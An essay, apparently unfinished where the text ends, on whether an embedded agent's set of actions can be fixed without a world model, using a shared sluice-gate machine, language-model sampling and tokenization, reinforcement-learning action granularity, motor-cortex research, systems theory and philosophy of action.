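# Whether an embedded agent's output channel can be fixed without a world model

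## What fixing an output channel involves

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that observes its environment and acts on it. An agent's output channel is the set of alternatives it selects among, together with the place where the selection takes effect. A chess program selects among legal moves, and the move appears on a board. A robot selects among motor commands, and the command goes down a cable. Most theories of rational action take the output channel as given. Specifying one is harder when the agent is a physical part of the world it acts on, because someone then has to say which part of the world is the agent and which events count as its actions. It is not obvious that anyone can do this without first having a model of how the world works.

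The difficulty matters most to people who want to share an agent but disagree about what the world contains. Suppose two landowners buy one machine to work a sluice gate between their properties. The first, an engineer, describes the valley in terms of flow rates, soil moisture and an aquifer. The second, a farmer, describes it in terms of fields, seasons and a spring that dries up when certain trees are felled, and she does not believe in the aquifer. To tell the machine which states of the valley are good, they would first have to agree on what a state of the valley consists of, and they may never do so. Agreeing on what the machine can do looks much easier, because it can only open or shut the gate. Each owner can then work out privately which action to prefer today, and the machine can weigh the two preferences. Researchers who formalise such an arrangement call the owners' decision problems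 compatible, meaning that they have the same actions and observations but may share nothing else.

Each owner here has a world model, a representation of what exists and how it changes, and uses it to predict the effects of an action. A world model's ontology is the set of things and variables that exist according to it. The aquifer is in the engineer's ontology but not the farmer's. A procedure is ontology-neutral if people with different ontologies can use it without anyone adopting another's. The owners are betting that a list of actions is ontology-neutral.

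An action label, meaning a bare symbol such as 0 or 1 with nothing said about what it does, is attractive because it seems to avoid the problem of finding physical things inside a model of the world. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, illustrates this problem with an agent scored by how much diamond it makes, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. In the formal theory Soares examines, the environment is a computer program plus a history of inputs and outputs. Although the goal is about as objective as a goal can be, somebody still has to find the part of the program's workings that represents carbon atoms. If the program computes quantum mechanics, the match between its contents and "atoms" may be convoluted and full of edge cases. Soares calls this the problem of ontology identification and leaves it open.

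### Alexei and Emmy

Whether an output channel can be fixed without a world model depends on whether the agent is part of its environment. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) collects older definitions of "agent", and two of them differ on this point. Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996) define it as a system situated within an environment and *part of* it. In the first definition the effectors are given, but in the second they are also part of the environment, so someone has to identify them.

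A Cartesian framing treats agent and environment as separate and interacting only through given inputs and outputs. The name comes from Descartes's separation of mind from body. *Cartesian agent*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the usual formal version as two distinct Turing machines (idealised computers), each of which reads what the other writes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credits the "Cartesian dualist" label to Orseau and Ring, who wrote about the alternative in 2012. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this clean separation, with well-defined channels for actions and observations, as the typical assumption of single-agent reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

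In a Cartesian framing, an agent's output channel can be fixed without a world model. Soares restates a problem from Marcus Hutter, who devised the idealised agent AIXI for it. The theorist first fixes a set of observations and a set of actions, and only then defines an environment as any program that takes the history so far and computes the next observation. A hypothesis about the environment can be as strange as one likes, but it must accept the same action symbols to count as a hypothesis. The action list is neutral between hypotheses because the theorist set up the problem that way.

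*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show what changes when there is no line between agent and environment. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. A function has a value for every input, including inputs nobody ever supplies. If Alexei ducks, the function still determines what jumping would have produced, and he can work that out because he can hold the whole game in his head. To choose well, he compares the results of the possible button presses and picks the best.

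Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same stuff as her environment, so it can alter, copy or predict her. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* gives the examples of a psychedelic mushroom, which changes how the eater thinks as well as what the eater perceives, and an anvil that the agent drops on its own head. Neither event can be described as just an input to the agent. Demski and Garrabrant's list of what sets embedded agents apart begins with their lack of well-defined input and output channels.

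Emmy has no function of the kind Alexei has, so her problem is worse than ignorance. Her action is a fact about her world, like the weather, and she only ever takes one. A full description of that world therefore contains a single history with a single choice, and has no place to insert a different one. Soares illustrates this with an agent and a world that are both deterministic. Their rules allow the agent exactly one output, and it is unclear what a question about any other output means. To answer such a question, one has to decide which surrounding facts to change along with the choice and which to hold fixed, and the history does not settle that.

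Probability looks like a way out. Emmy could ask how likely an outcome *o* is given an action *a*, using the ordinary definition

$$P(o \mid a) = \frac{P(o \wedge a)}{P(a)}.$$

But an agent that can reason about itself may know that it will not do *a*. Then *P(a)* and the top of the fraction are both 0, and 0/0 is undefined. If the agent is slightly unsure, the fraction can be computed but still isn't trustworthy, because the worlds in which Emmy does something she almost never does may mostly be ones where her hardware has failed.

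Copies of the agent raise another problem. Emmy's world is bigger than she is, so it may contain a second machine with the same source code and the same experiences. When she considers a different action, she has to decide whether to imagine one machine behaving differently or both. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this depends on how she draws the boundary around herself. The boundary assigns each variable to the agent, the environment or the interface between them.

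Choosing an action is also a physical process, and it can affect the outcome. In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but finding out how to do it requires reversing a hash, which takes a great deal of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys its contents if the agent gets too hot. The agent gets 1 for P and 10 for X if it stays cool, and 0 for either if it overheats. An agent that tries to reverse the hash, gives up and outputs P may therefore get nothing, while another agent that outputs P without overheating gets its prize. The action's label doesn't determine the outcome, even when the box and its rules are held fixed. Soares points out that no pairing of agent and environment in Hutter's framework captures the game, because an agent in that framework affects the world only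 through its listed actions.

People write down situations like Emmy's as functions in every decision theory textbook, but they do so from outside the situation. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who can consider plugging different agents into a problem has already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with a hole for the agent, "which is most of the work!" They make this remark in passing, but I think it is the most important one in their paper for the two landowners, whose plan assumes that somebody has already made this division.

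### Naming, locating and attributing

Fixing an output channel involves three separate tasks. Naming means listing the action labels. Locating means specifying which physical events count as emitting one of those labels. Attributing means specifying which later events still count as the agent's doing.

Naming the outputs is the easy part, because a designer can write down {0, 1} without any beliefs about the world. The Heating Up game shows the limit of naming, though. {P, X} is a complete list of labels, but it doesn't include the agent's heat, which decides the outcome.

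Soares's own questions are about locating. He asks how to find the agent in an environment that contains one, and how to identify the actions it could have taken. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) notes that even the source code does not always make clear which lines are the agent and which are the environment, as when a simple learning program is written as a single sequence of instructions. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that an observer has to choose a system's boundary before asking whether the system is the source of its own actions, and that even a thermostat's boundary can be drawn in several ways.

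*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact treatment of an agent inside its world. The environment is an unlimited collection of cells that all follow the same local rule. The paper's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which each cell is black or white and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent consists of three finite regions of cells, X for input, Y for output and Θ for internal state, and two functions that compute the output and the next internal state from the input and current internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent's environment is a partially observable Markov decision process if, for some number of steps *k*, X consists of exactly the cells outside Θ that are needed to work out what Θ will hold *k* steps later. Such a process is the ordinary Cartesian set-up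 for an agent that sees only part of a changing state.

This helps the owners somewhat, because it means an embedded agent can have a clean interface. But the definition takes X, Y and Θ as given, and checking the condition requires knowing the rule by which cells change, which is a full world model. The condition also constrains only the input cells. Whoever writes the definition can choose any cells as Y, provided the output function determines what they hold.

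Attributing effects to the machine has no natural stopping place either. The machine emits a 1, the gate opens, a field gets wet, and a neighbour downstream digs a ditch. Most people stop saying that the machine did it somewhere along that series, but not all at the same point. The point may also move over time. Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. A gate position that the machine at first only observes might later count as one of its actions, once the machine can set it reliably.

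Several procedures have been proposed for these jobs, including statistical ones that look for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside. Each can be tested by listing what someone must already know about the world before running it. The list includes any claim about the world that someone could be wrong about, such as that a certain piece of copper carries the symbol "1", but not stipulations, such as that "1" is one of the labels. If the list is empty, the procedure needs no world model. Otherwise it does need one, but if the list is short and both owners already believe everything on it, the procedure may still be ontology-neutral for them, which could be all they require.

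### The controller, the wire, the motor and the gate

In the landowners' machine, a controller writes code 0 or 1 to a wire. The wire drives a motor, which opens the gate on a 1 and shuts it on a 0. The output could be the code, the voltage on the wire, the turning of the motor, or the movement of the gate.

The conventional answer in reinforcement learning is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. Sutton and Barto's textbook gives this general rule in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, and counts a robot's motors and mechanical linkages, and an animal's muscles and skeleton, as part of the environment. By that rule, the motor and the gate belong to the environment. The wire is less clear, because the controller can set the voltage freely as long as the wire is intact, the power is on, and nobody has connected a second controller to the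 other end. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing what the controller can change at will, so that knowledge goes on the list.

Events in the world can also change the chain after the owners have described it. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats an embodied agent's sensors, policy and actuators as a subset of the environment's own state. It considers agents for which events in the environment, such as growing or losing a limb, change how the policy's outputs map to actions. Similarly, if someone swapped two leads on the gate's motor, the controller would still write 1, but the gate would shut.

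A machine behaves the same way wherever its owners say its output is, but the choice may still affect how its actions are valued. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines the matching question on the input side. Many programs that learn to play video games shrink the screen image before processing it, and one can count the shrinking as part of the agent or as part of the environment. Many learning algorithms run identically either way, but the value of an action, meaning the reward to expect after taking it, changes. In Jiang's smallest example, there are two equally likely situations that the learner cannot tell apart, and the only available action gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If the blurring that hides the difference is counted as part of the environment, there is one situation, where the action is worth 0.5, but if it is counted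 as part of the agent, there are two, where the action is worth 1 and 0. A standard performance guarantee is 0.5 under the first choice and −0.5 under the second, for the same learner with the same data.

The value of an output also depends on where the output channel ends. Suppose an open gate is worth 10 to the engineer, a shut one is worth nothing, and the motor stalls one time in ten. If the output is the code, sending 1 to open the gate is worth 9 on average. If the output is the gate's movement, opening is worth 10, and a stall means the machine never took that action. Two owners who draw the line in different places will assign different values to what they both call "open", and a machine that weighs their preferences will be adding values of different things.

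They may not notice until something breaks. Suppose that one cold night the log shows a 1, but the motor stalls on ice and the gate stays shut. The engineer reads the log and concludes that the machine opened the gate, as agreed, and that the motor failed. The farmer, who has never looked at the log, concludes that the machine left the gate shut. Their agreement listed two actions but did not say where along the chain an action happens.

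## Choosing the level at which to list actions

The owners could have avoided their quarrel over the frozen motor by writing down, next to the two labels, where in the machine a label takes effect. They had several points to choose from. A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting its next piece. It is useful for comparing these points because engineers built every stage of its output and can inspect each one. Suppose the owners replace their controller with a language model. It reads the day's measurements and writes a short command, which a second program turns into a signal for the motor.

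### From probabilities to a moving gate

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model's network outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A separate routine, the sampler, then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities.

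The sampler has settings of its own. The best known is the temperature *T*, which turns each probability $p_i$ into

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

before the draw. If the network gives "open" 0.73 and "shut" 0.27, the sampler picks "open" 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5, and as *T* approaches 0 it always picks "open". The network computes the same vector in all three cases. If the output is the vector, the machine did the same thing each time. If the output is the token, whoever set the temperature had a hand in the choice.

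Next, software looks up the chosen numbers and joins the pieces into text. *LangMAP* (2026) states formally that this joining is not one-to-one, so several token sequences can give the same string. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) gives an example from Llama 2. The model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "Tokens" into *Tok* and *ens*, but *Tok*, *en* and *s* also spell it. Researchers call the tokenizer's split canonical, but the model can emit the three-token version when it generates text.

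*Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains why more than one sequence of tokens can spell the same text. A typical tokenizer starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Because the smaller pieces stay in the vocabulary, the number of ways to spell a text grows exponentially with its length.

If we list actions as tokens, the two spellings of "Tokens" are different actions, and one takes two decisions while the other takes three. If we list texts instead, they are the same action, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its spellings. For example, if the model gave the first spelling a probability of 0.20 and the second 0.01, and there were no other spellings, the text would have a probability of 0.21. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* proves that reasoning about such sums is computationally hard, but finds that in practice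 the probability of the canonical spelling alone is very close to the total.

The spelling can still matter afterwards, because the tokens stay in the model's input while it predicts the next one. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests for this kind of effect by giving a model the same string split into tokens in different ways, so any difference in the answers must come from the split. *Broken Tokens?* ran a similar comparison and found models fairly robust, while the later paper reports that robustness depends on the language. A program that receives only the text, such as the gate, can't respond to how it was split, so two actions on the token list may affect the model differently but have the same effect on the gate.

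The text then goes to a parser, which checks whether it has the form of a command. `set_gate(open)` and `set_gate( open )` are different texts, but a tolerant parser treats them as one command, or tool call. `set_gate(opne)` is a text that isn't a call. Someone who updates the parser can change which texts count as which calls without touching the model. Finally the call reaches the motor, and the gate moves unless there is ice on it. (Whether a tool that carries out a call becomes part of the agent is a question about attributing.)

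With each step towards the gate, the owners must know more to say which action occurred. For the vector, they must know the network and its input, and that the hardware is working. For the token, they must also know the result of the draw. The text then requires the vocabulary, the call requires the parser's rules, and the effect requires looking at the gate. If the only aim were to minimise what the owners must know, it would be best to list actions as vectors.

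But the owners also have to say which action they prefer, and this is easier when the actions are listed by their effects. The farmer can say whether she wants the gate open. She can't say whether she wants a probability of 0.73 on one token and 0.27 on another until somebody explains the sampler, the vocabulary, the parser and the motor. Listing actions closer to the computation means the owners need less knowledge to locate them but more to value them, so the need for a world model shifts from the first task to the second. The choice of level also changes the number of actions listed, which can change the result if the owners vote on them.

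### Tokens or turns

People who train language models to act have to choose this level. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts the model to make actions with good results more likely, so someone has to define what counts as an action. Traditionally, according to *SPIRAL* (2025), each token is an action. *SPIRAL*, which trains models by having them play games against themselves, instead treats the complete response in each turn as the action.

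Suppose a model answers one question with a hundred tokens and then gets a score. If each token is an action, the model made a hundred decisions in an environment that only appended each token to the text. If the whole response is one action, it made a single decision, and *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that the task then becomes a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a situation, chooses once and collects a reward. But the list of possible actions is much longer. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, which can form more than 10^450 sequences of a hundred tokens, so a designer can't write out the list and can only give a rule for what belongs on it.

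Most recent work on agents that use tools favours turns over tokens as the unit of action. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that the text grows by one token at a time while the model is writing, but by a whole block when a tool replies. Many training methods use a critic, a second network that estimates how well things will go from a given point, and these jumps make its estimates noisier. *Agent-R1* (2025) also uses the round of interaction as its unit, and allows an action to be a reply in ordinary language, a tool call or both. *Stratagem* (2026) adds that the reward usually arrives only at the end, when it is hard to tell which of several thousand tokens led to it.

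These models usually reason in writing before they act, and the papers differ on whether that reasoning is part of the action. In *Stratagem*, an action consists of the reasoning and an executable part. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) defines actions as operations that face the environment, and separates a response's reasoning tokens from its action tokens. The sentence "the field is dry, so I should open the gate" would therefore be part of the action under the first definition but preparation for it under the second.

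How much difference the choice makes depends on the training method. A basic method changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises the logarithm of an action's probability, multiplied by the action's advantage, meaning how much better things went than expected. The probability of a response *y* to a text *s* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add:

$$\log \pi(y \mid s) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid s, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

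If every token gets the same advantage as the whole response, treating each token as an action gives the same update as treating the response as one action. The popular method GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage. The updates differ when a critic estimates a separate advantage for each token, or when the method limits how far one update may move a probability, because that limit can apply to each token or to the whole response.

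*VAGEN* (2025), which trains agents that also take in images, combines the two levels. It computes an advantage for each turn, adds it to the advantage of the turn's last token, and then passes the result back through the earlier tokens. This is sensible if the aim is to train a model well, and none of this research depends on there being one correct level. But an engineer who picks a level because training goes better already has a measure of "better", whereas the owners want to settle the list before they agree on any such measure.

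### Cortex, muscle and movement

Nobody designed an animal's output channel, so there is no predefined vocabulary of actions to consult. When a monkey reaches for something, cells in its motor cortex become active, their signals pass through the spinal cord, muscles contract, and the arm moves. An observer could try to list the monkey's actions as patterns of activity in the motor cortex, but this is difficult because the same cells are also active when the monkey keeps still.

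Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, looked for a reason why this activity doesn't move the arm. Their monkeys saw a target on a screen but had to wait for a signal before reaching for it, along a straight or a curved path. The researchers recorded from the primary motor cortex and from the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. They then modelled the activity of each muscle as a weighted sum of neural signals,

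$$X_i(t) = \sum_j W_{ij} N_j(t),$$

where $X_i$ is the activity of muscle *i*, $N_j$ is the *j*th neural signal and $W_{ij}$ is a weight. They estimated the weights from the period when the arm was moving and applied them to the waiting period. The predicted muscle activity came out very small, although the neurons were far from quiet.

The signals had mostly cancelled. If a muscle depends equally on two neurons, and one speeds up by five spikes a second while the other slows down by five, the muscle gets the same total as before. Patterns that cancel like this make up the null space of *W*. Such patterns always exist when neurons outnumber muscles. With six independent neural signals and three muscles, at least three dimensions of neural activity have no effect on any muscle. Kaufman and colleagues concluded that the cortex can prepare a reach in these dimensions without starting it. They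 found evidence of the same cancellation between the premotor and the primary motor cortex, so activity in one brain area can fail to count as output even to another brain area.

Lebedev (2017), in a commentary with the same title, doubts parts of this. Georgopoulos and colleagues had earlier used the same type of weighted sum and found that it already pointed towards the coming movement during the wait. Kaufman's monkeys, unlike those in the earlier work, had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, and gaze direction affects these neurons. Lebedev also objects to treating the weights as physical connections, because they come from correlations. The activity of a neuron and a muscle can rise and fall together when something else drives both.

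The account may not extend to other movements either. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied the region of monkey cortex that controls smooth eye movements. Preparatory activity there predicted the movement, which counts against the null-space explanation. They propose that the region's output sets how strongly the eyes respond to what the monkey sees, so the output can rise without moving the eyes.

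Even if Kaufman and colleagues are right about the arm, an observer can't identify the outputs from cortical recordings alone. Which patterns are outputs depends on *W*, and estimating *W* requires muscle recordings. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (2024) extends the analysis to many brain regions, and it also starts by finding the patterns that best match downstream activity, in this case in the nuclei that drive licking.

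In a brain-computer interface, a computer reads the activity of some neurons and uses it to move a cursor. The researchers choose *W*, the mapping from activity to movement, as Hennig and colleagues note in *Constraints on neural redundancy* (2018). In *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning* (2022), two macaques with electrodes implanted in the motor and premotor cortex learned to steer a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets for juice. A fixed formula moved the cursor using signals from one group of neurons, the direct neurons. The researchers also recorded other neurons, the indirect ones, but did not use them to move the cursor. Over the course of 15 blocks of 150 trials, both animals hit more targets and got to them faster.

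Both groups of neurons came from the same areas of cortex. A neuron was direct because the researchers' formula included it. In *Brain-machine interface cursor position only weakly affects monkey and human motor cortical activity* (2018), the set also changed from session to session. Each time, the researchers randomly picked two-thirds of one monkey's available electrodes and three-quarters of another's to control the cursor. A cell could therefore be part of the output channel one day and not the next without any change in the cell itself.

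Perhaps a brain learns the difference by itself and changes only the neurons that the interface reads. *Transitioning from global to local computational strategies during brain-machine interface learning* (2024) reviews the evidence, which is mixed. In some experiments the indirect neurons, which the interface doesn't read, hardly changed, while in others they also changed, in various ways. Either way, the animal would be learning a boundary that the researchers had already drawn.

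This is the closest example so far to fixing outputs by stipulation. The researchers decide which electrodes count, so they can't be wrong about which ones do. They can still be wrong about whether an electrode is picking up the same cell as yesterday, and they could only do the experiment because they controlled everything between the neuron and the cursor.

### Absolute control and shared variables

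Sutton and Barto's rule seems to offer a way to choose the level without simply stipulating one. They assign anything the agent can't change arbitrarily to the environment, and they describe the boundary as the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. A player may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works, but the cube is still part of the environment.

The rule identifies what a given agent controls, so it can't be used to decide what counts as the agent. Someone must decide that before applying the rule to the language model. The network fully determines the probability vector, but it determines the token only when the temperature is close to 0. The boundary therefore falls before the sampler if the agent is the network alone, and after it if the agent includes the sampler.

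Sutton and Barto allow the boundary between agent and environment to be drawn differently for different purposes. They note that one robot may contain several agents, with one agent's decisions forming part of the situation another faces. In practice, they write, the boundary is settled once someone has selected the states, actions and rewards of a particular task. The rule as they present it is therefore good advice for a designer who already has a task in mind, but applying it requires a list of actions that has already been chosen.

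In *Remarks on Modeling Interconnected Systems* (2009), the control theorist Jan Willems makes a more basic objection to starting with inputs and outputs. He argues that physical laws don't contain them. A law specifies which values of several variables can occur together. In a resistor, for example, voltage equals current times resistance, whether one sets the voltage and reads off the current or sets the current and reads off the voltage.

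Willems therefore describes a system by its behaviour, which he defines as the set of all histories of its variables that the laws allow. Given this set, one may find that the variables divide into inputs, which the surroundings can set freely, and outputs, which follow from the inputs. Zerz (2008) adds in *Behavioral Systems Theory*, a survey of this approach, that several divisions are in general valid. If Willems is right, asking for the outputs before the world model gets the order backwards, because one works out the division into inputs and outputs from a model of the system.

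Connections have no built-in direction in this picture either. Joining two electrical terminals makes their voltages equal, and the currents into them add up to zero. Welding two metal parts makes their positions equal at the weld, and the forces on them there cancel. If an engineer had described each part as taking a force as input and giving a position as output, the weld would join input to input and output to output, which a diagram with arrows running from outputs to inputs cannot show.

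The landowners' wire is a connection of this kind. Suppose the controller contains a 12-volt supply with an internal resistance of 1 ohm, and the running motor acts like a resistance of 5 ohms. The current is then 12/(1 + 5) = 2 amperes, and the voltage on the wire is 10 volts. If the motor stalls and its resistance falls to 1 ohm, the current rises to 6 amperes and the voltage drops to 6 volts. If the owners had agreed to count anything above 8 volts as a 1, a block of ice downstream that stalled the motor would have changed the machine's action, even though the controller did the same thing in both cases.

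An engineer can prevent this with a better supply. With an internal resistance of 0.01 ohms, the voltage stays between 11.8 and 12 volts whether or not the motor stalls. Willems accepts that inputs and outputs may suit signal processing and some parts of feedback control. A controller is a signal processor, built so that what happens downstream has almost no effect upstream, so it is fair to call its voltage an output. But this depends on the power supply's low internal resistance, which someone has to measure and which can change, so it goes on the list of things the owners must know.

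### One problem with two guarantees

If a machine behaves the same way under every description, the owners might decide that the level doesn't matter. Jiang's example of two situations that a learner can't tell apart, one paying 1 and the other 0, shows how the description can matter even then. The learner estimates 0.5 for both. The guarantees of 0.5 and −0.5 come from the same theorem, by which the learner's expected reward will be at least

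$$v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}.$$

Here $v^*$ is the best achievable expected reward, which is 0.5. *C* measures how well the data cover the available actions, and equals 1 because there is only one action. $\epsilon$ is the error from limited data, which Jiang sets to 0. $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average squared difference between the true values and the closest estimate the learner can represent.

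If the blurring of the two situations is part of the environment, the estimate is right, $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. If it is part of the agent, the estimate is off by 0.5 each time and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is 0.25. The guarantee is then 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because no reward is below 0. Jiang repairs the theorem by requiring the estimates to be right only on average over data the learner could encounter, which makes the guarantee 0.5 under both descriptions.

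Some algorithms, such as fitted Q-iteration, don't have this problem. Fitted Q-iteration learns from a fixed record of situations, actions, rewards and next situations. It repeatedly adjusts its estimates to match the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next situation. It uses each situation only to compute an estimate, which is the same number wherever an observer draws the boundary.

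Monte Carlo tree search chooses an action by playing out many possible futures from the present situation, so it has to return to that situation repeatedly. In a video game, it can do this by restoring a copy of the computer's memory, or by restarting the game and repeating everything seen and done so far. Copying the memory also copies the state of the random number generator, so the same "random" events follow every time and the search can plan as if it knew them in advance.

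Jiang calls the description that this kind of copying assumes "boundary 0". Every problem has one, because a modeller can imagine drawing all the random numbers before the start and treat them as a hidden part of the starting situation. After that nothing is random, and the best policy belongs to an agent that can see every future coin toss. Jiang gives a case where copying such an agent teaches a learner nothing. At the last step there are two possible states, each with a different winning action. The expert can see which state it is in and always wins, so it has no reason to act sensibly in the earlier steps. The learner can't see the state, and it needed to learn how to act in those earlier steps.

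Jiang moves the boundary on the observation side and leaves the actions unchanged. The same point applies to outputs, as the language model's sampler shows. Suppose an open gate is worth 10, a shut gate is worth 0, and the motor always works. The sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "open" if the number is below the probability of "open". If the output is the probability vector and the draw is an unknown part of the environment, a vector with 0.73 on "open" is worth 7.3. If the description of the environment includes the next draw, and that draw is 0.80, the same vector is worth 0 and a vector with 0.88 on "open" is worth 10. If the output is the token, "open" is worth 10 and the draw is part of how the agent chose it.

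The gate opens equally often under all three descriptions. But the owners must agree on where to put the draw, as well as on where the output channel ends, before the machine can add up their values.

### Numbered outputs and the Bolivian economy

Philosophers of mind met a version of this problem in the 1970s. According to functionalism, a mental state such as pain is whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, outputs and other mental states. Functionalists liked this because it allows very different bodies to have the same kind of mind, but it also requires a description of inputs and outputs that fits all those bodies. Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, argues that every description he knows of fits either too few systems or too many.

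One approach is to number the outputs (output 1, output 2 and so on) without describing them further. These labels assume nothing about the world, but Block objects that almost anything can then fit the description. He imagines a rich sheik who takes control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its finances so that certain quantities affect one another exactly as the sheik's own inputs, mental states and outputs do. The quantities can be as artificial as he likes, such as the fifth derivative of the balance of payments. By the numbered description, the economy would now have the sheik's mind, which Block takes to be plainly false.

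The other approach is to describe the outputs physically. Describing them as movements of arms and legs leaves out snakes and any creature that acts on the world through strong magnetic fields, and describing them as nerve impulses leaves out machines. A functionalist could join separate descriptions for each species with "or", but the result would not explain what all creatures in pain have in common, and functionalists had rejected that kind of list when their opponents offered it.

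Block's last example resembles the monkeys with cursors. He asks the reader to imagine being so badly burned that the best remaining way to communicate is by electrical brain activity. An exciting thought produces a pattern that listeners read as a dot in Morse code, and a dull thought produces a dash. The brain is then part of the output device. Functionalists say that no single physical description covers everything that can realise a mental state. If such states can also serve as outputs, no single physical description covers every possible output either.

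Block presents this as shifting the burden of proof, not as a refutation, and functionalists can answer in several ways. They can accept the conclusion about Bolivia. An economy with the full organisation of a human mind, including the right response to every input it might have received, would be nothing like an ordinary economy, so intuitions about it may be unreliable. They can also give up on a single description for all creatures, as David Lewis did in 1980 when he identified pain with whatever state plays the role of pain in a given population. Humans and Martians can then have different outputs, though Block could still ask what makes both states pain. Others hope that a mature psychology will show where the inside of an organism ends. Block expects a theory based on humans to leave out creatures whose minds work differently, and he doubts that anyone can yet say whether a psychology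 of all possible minds could exist.

The most useful reply for the landowners is to describe outputs by their relation to things outside the body, such as getting water or moving away from a fire. Philosophers call this long-arm functionalism. A snake, a person and a magnetic creature can all get water, but a change in Bolivia's balance of payments doesn't get water. This avoids much of the dilemma, but it puts water and fire into the description of the outputs, so everyone who uses the description needs an ontology that contains them.

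The owners have an easier task than the functionalists, because they only need to describe one machine. They can define an action as "more than 8 volts on this wire" even though that definition covers no other agent. The definition becomes too narrow for them when the wire corrodes and they replace it with a radio link. They then have to decide which radio pulse corresponds to the old 1, and their agreement about voltages doesn't cover that. They will probably choose the pulse that opens the gate, which means identifying the action by its effect.

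## Keeping only what the agent can be sure of doing

If the owners identify an action by its effect, their list will include "open the gate" and "shut the gate". On a frosty night the machine may be unable to open the gate, whatever it selects. So besides picking a level, the owners have to decide which items are the machine's to choose. The obvious rule is to keep only what it can be sure of doing. Philosophers have tried for decades to apply this rule, mostly to people, and it is hard to say what should remain on the list.

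### One movement, many descriptions

A man moves his finger, which flips a switch, which turns on a light, which warns a prowler that someone is home. Donald Davidson argued that the man did only one thing, which was to move his finger. "Turned on the light" and "warned the prowler" describe that same event by mentioning some of its effects. Joel Feinberg had called this the accordion effect, because a speaker can squeeze the description of an act down to a small movement or stretch it to include its effects.

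In "Agency" (1971), Davidson calls an action primitive if the agent does not do it by doing something else. A man may turn on a light by moving his finger, but he doesn't move his finger by doing anything else. Descriptions that mention the effects, such as "turning on the light", refer to the same event as "moving his finger", so Davidson concludes that every action is primitive. He writes, "We never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature."

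In the owners' machine, the nearest thing to a bodily movement is putting a voltage on the wire. On Davidson's view, "opened the gate", "watered the field" and "made the neighbour dig a ditch" could all describe that one event. Attribution could then stop at the voltage, because the machine would do nothing further. But anyone who uses any of these descriptions has to know what the voltage caused, and somebody must already have decided that the machine's body ends at the wire.

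Some philosophers think Davidson counts too little as part of an action. Leiter Reports (2011), a philosophy blog, presents the view that walking, hammering and skiing do not consist of bodily movements plus the events they cause. Nobody can walk without a surface that pushes back, so on this view the surface is part of the activity. A list of leg movements would then leave out part of what the walker does.

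Others think Davidson still attributes too much to the agent. In *Action and Trying*, McGinn imagines a physiotherapist asking a patient to move a paralysed arm. The patient tries and fails, much as he might fail to lift a heavy weight. Since the body is part of nature too, McGinn suggests it would be more accurate to say that we never do more than try. Hume similarly held that an act of volition comes first and the motion of the limbs follows, and George quotes him next to Davidson in *Action, Behavior, and Bodily Movement*.

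These philosophers disagree about what an action is. A decision theorist instead wants a list of alternatives to calculate with, and for that purpose there is a strong reason to side with McGinn.

### Why doubt moves the list inward

Decision theory tells an agent to take the option with the highest expected utility, where an option is an alternative that the agent should compare with the others. In the simplest version, the expected utility of an option *X* is

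$$EU(X) = \sum_O U(O)\, Cr(O \mid X),$$

where *U(O)* is the utility of an outcome *O* and *Cr(O | X)* is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that *O* will follow if *X* is true.

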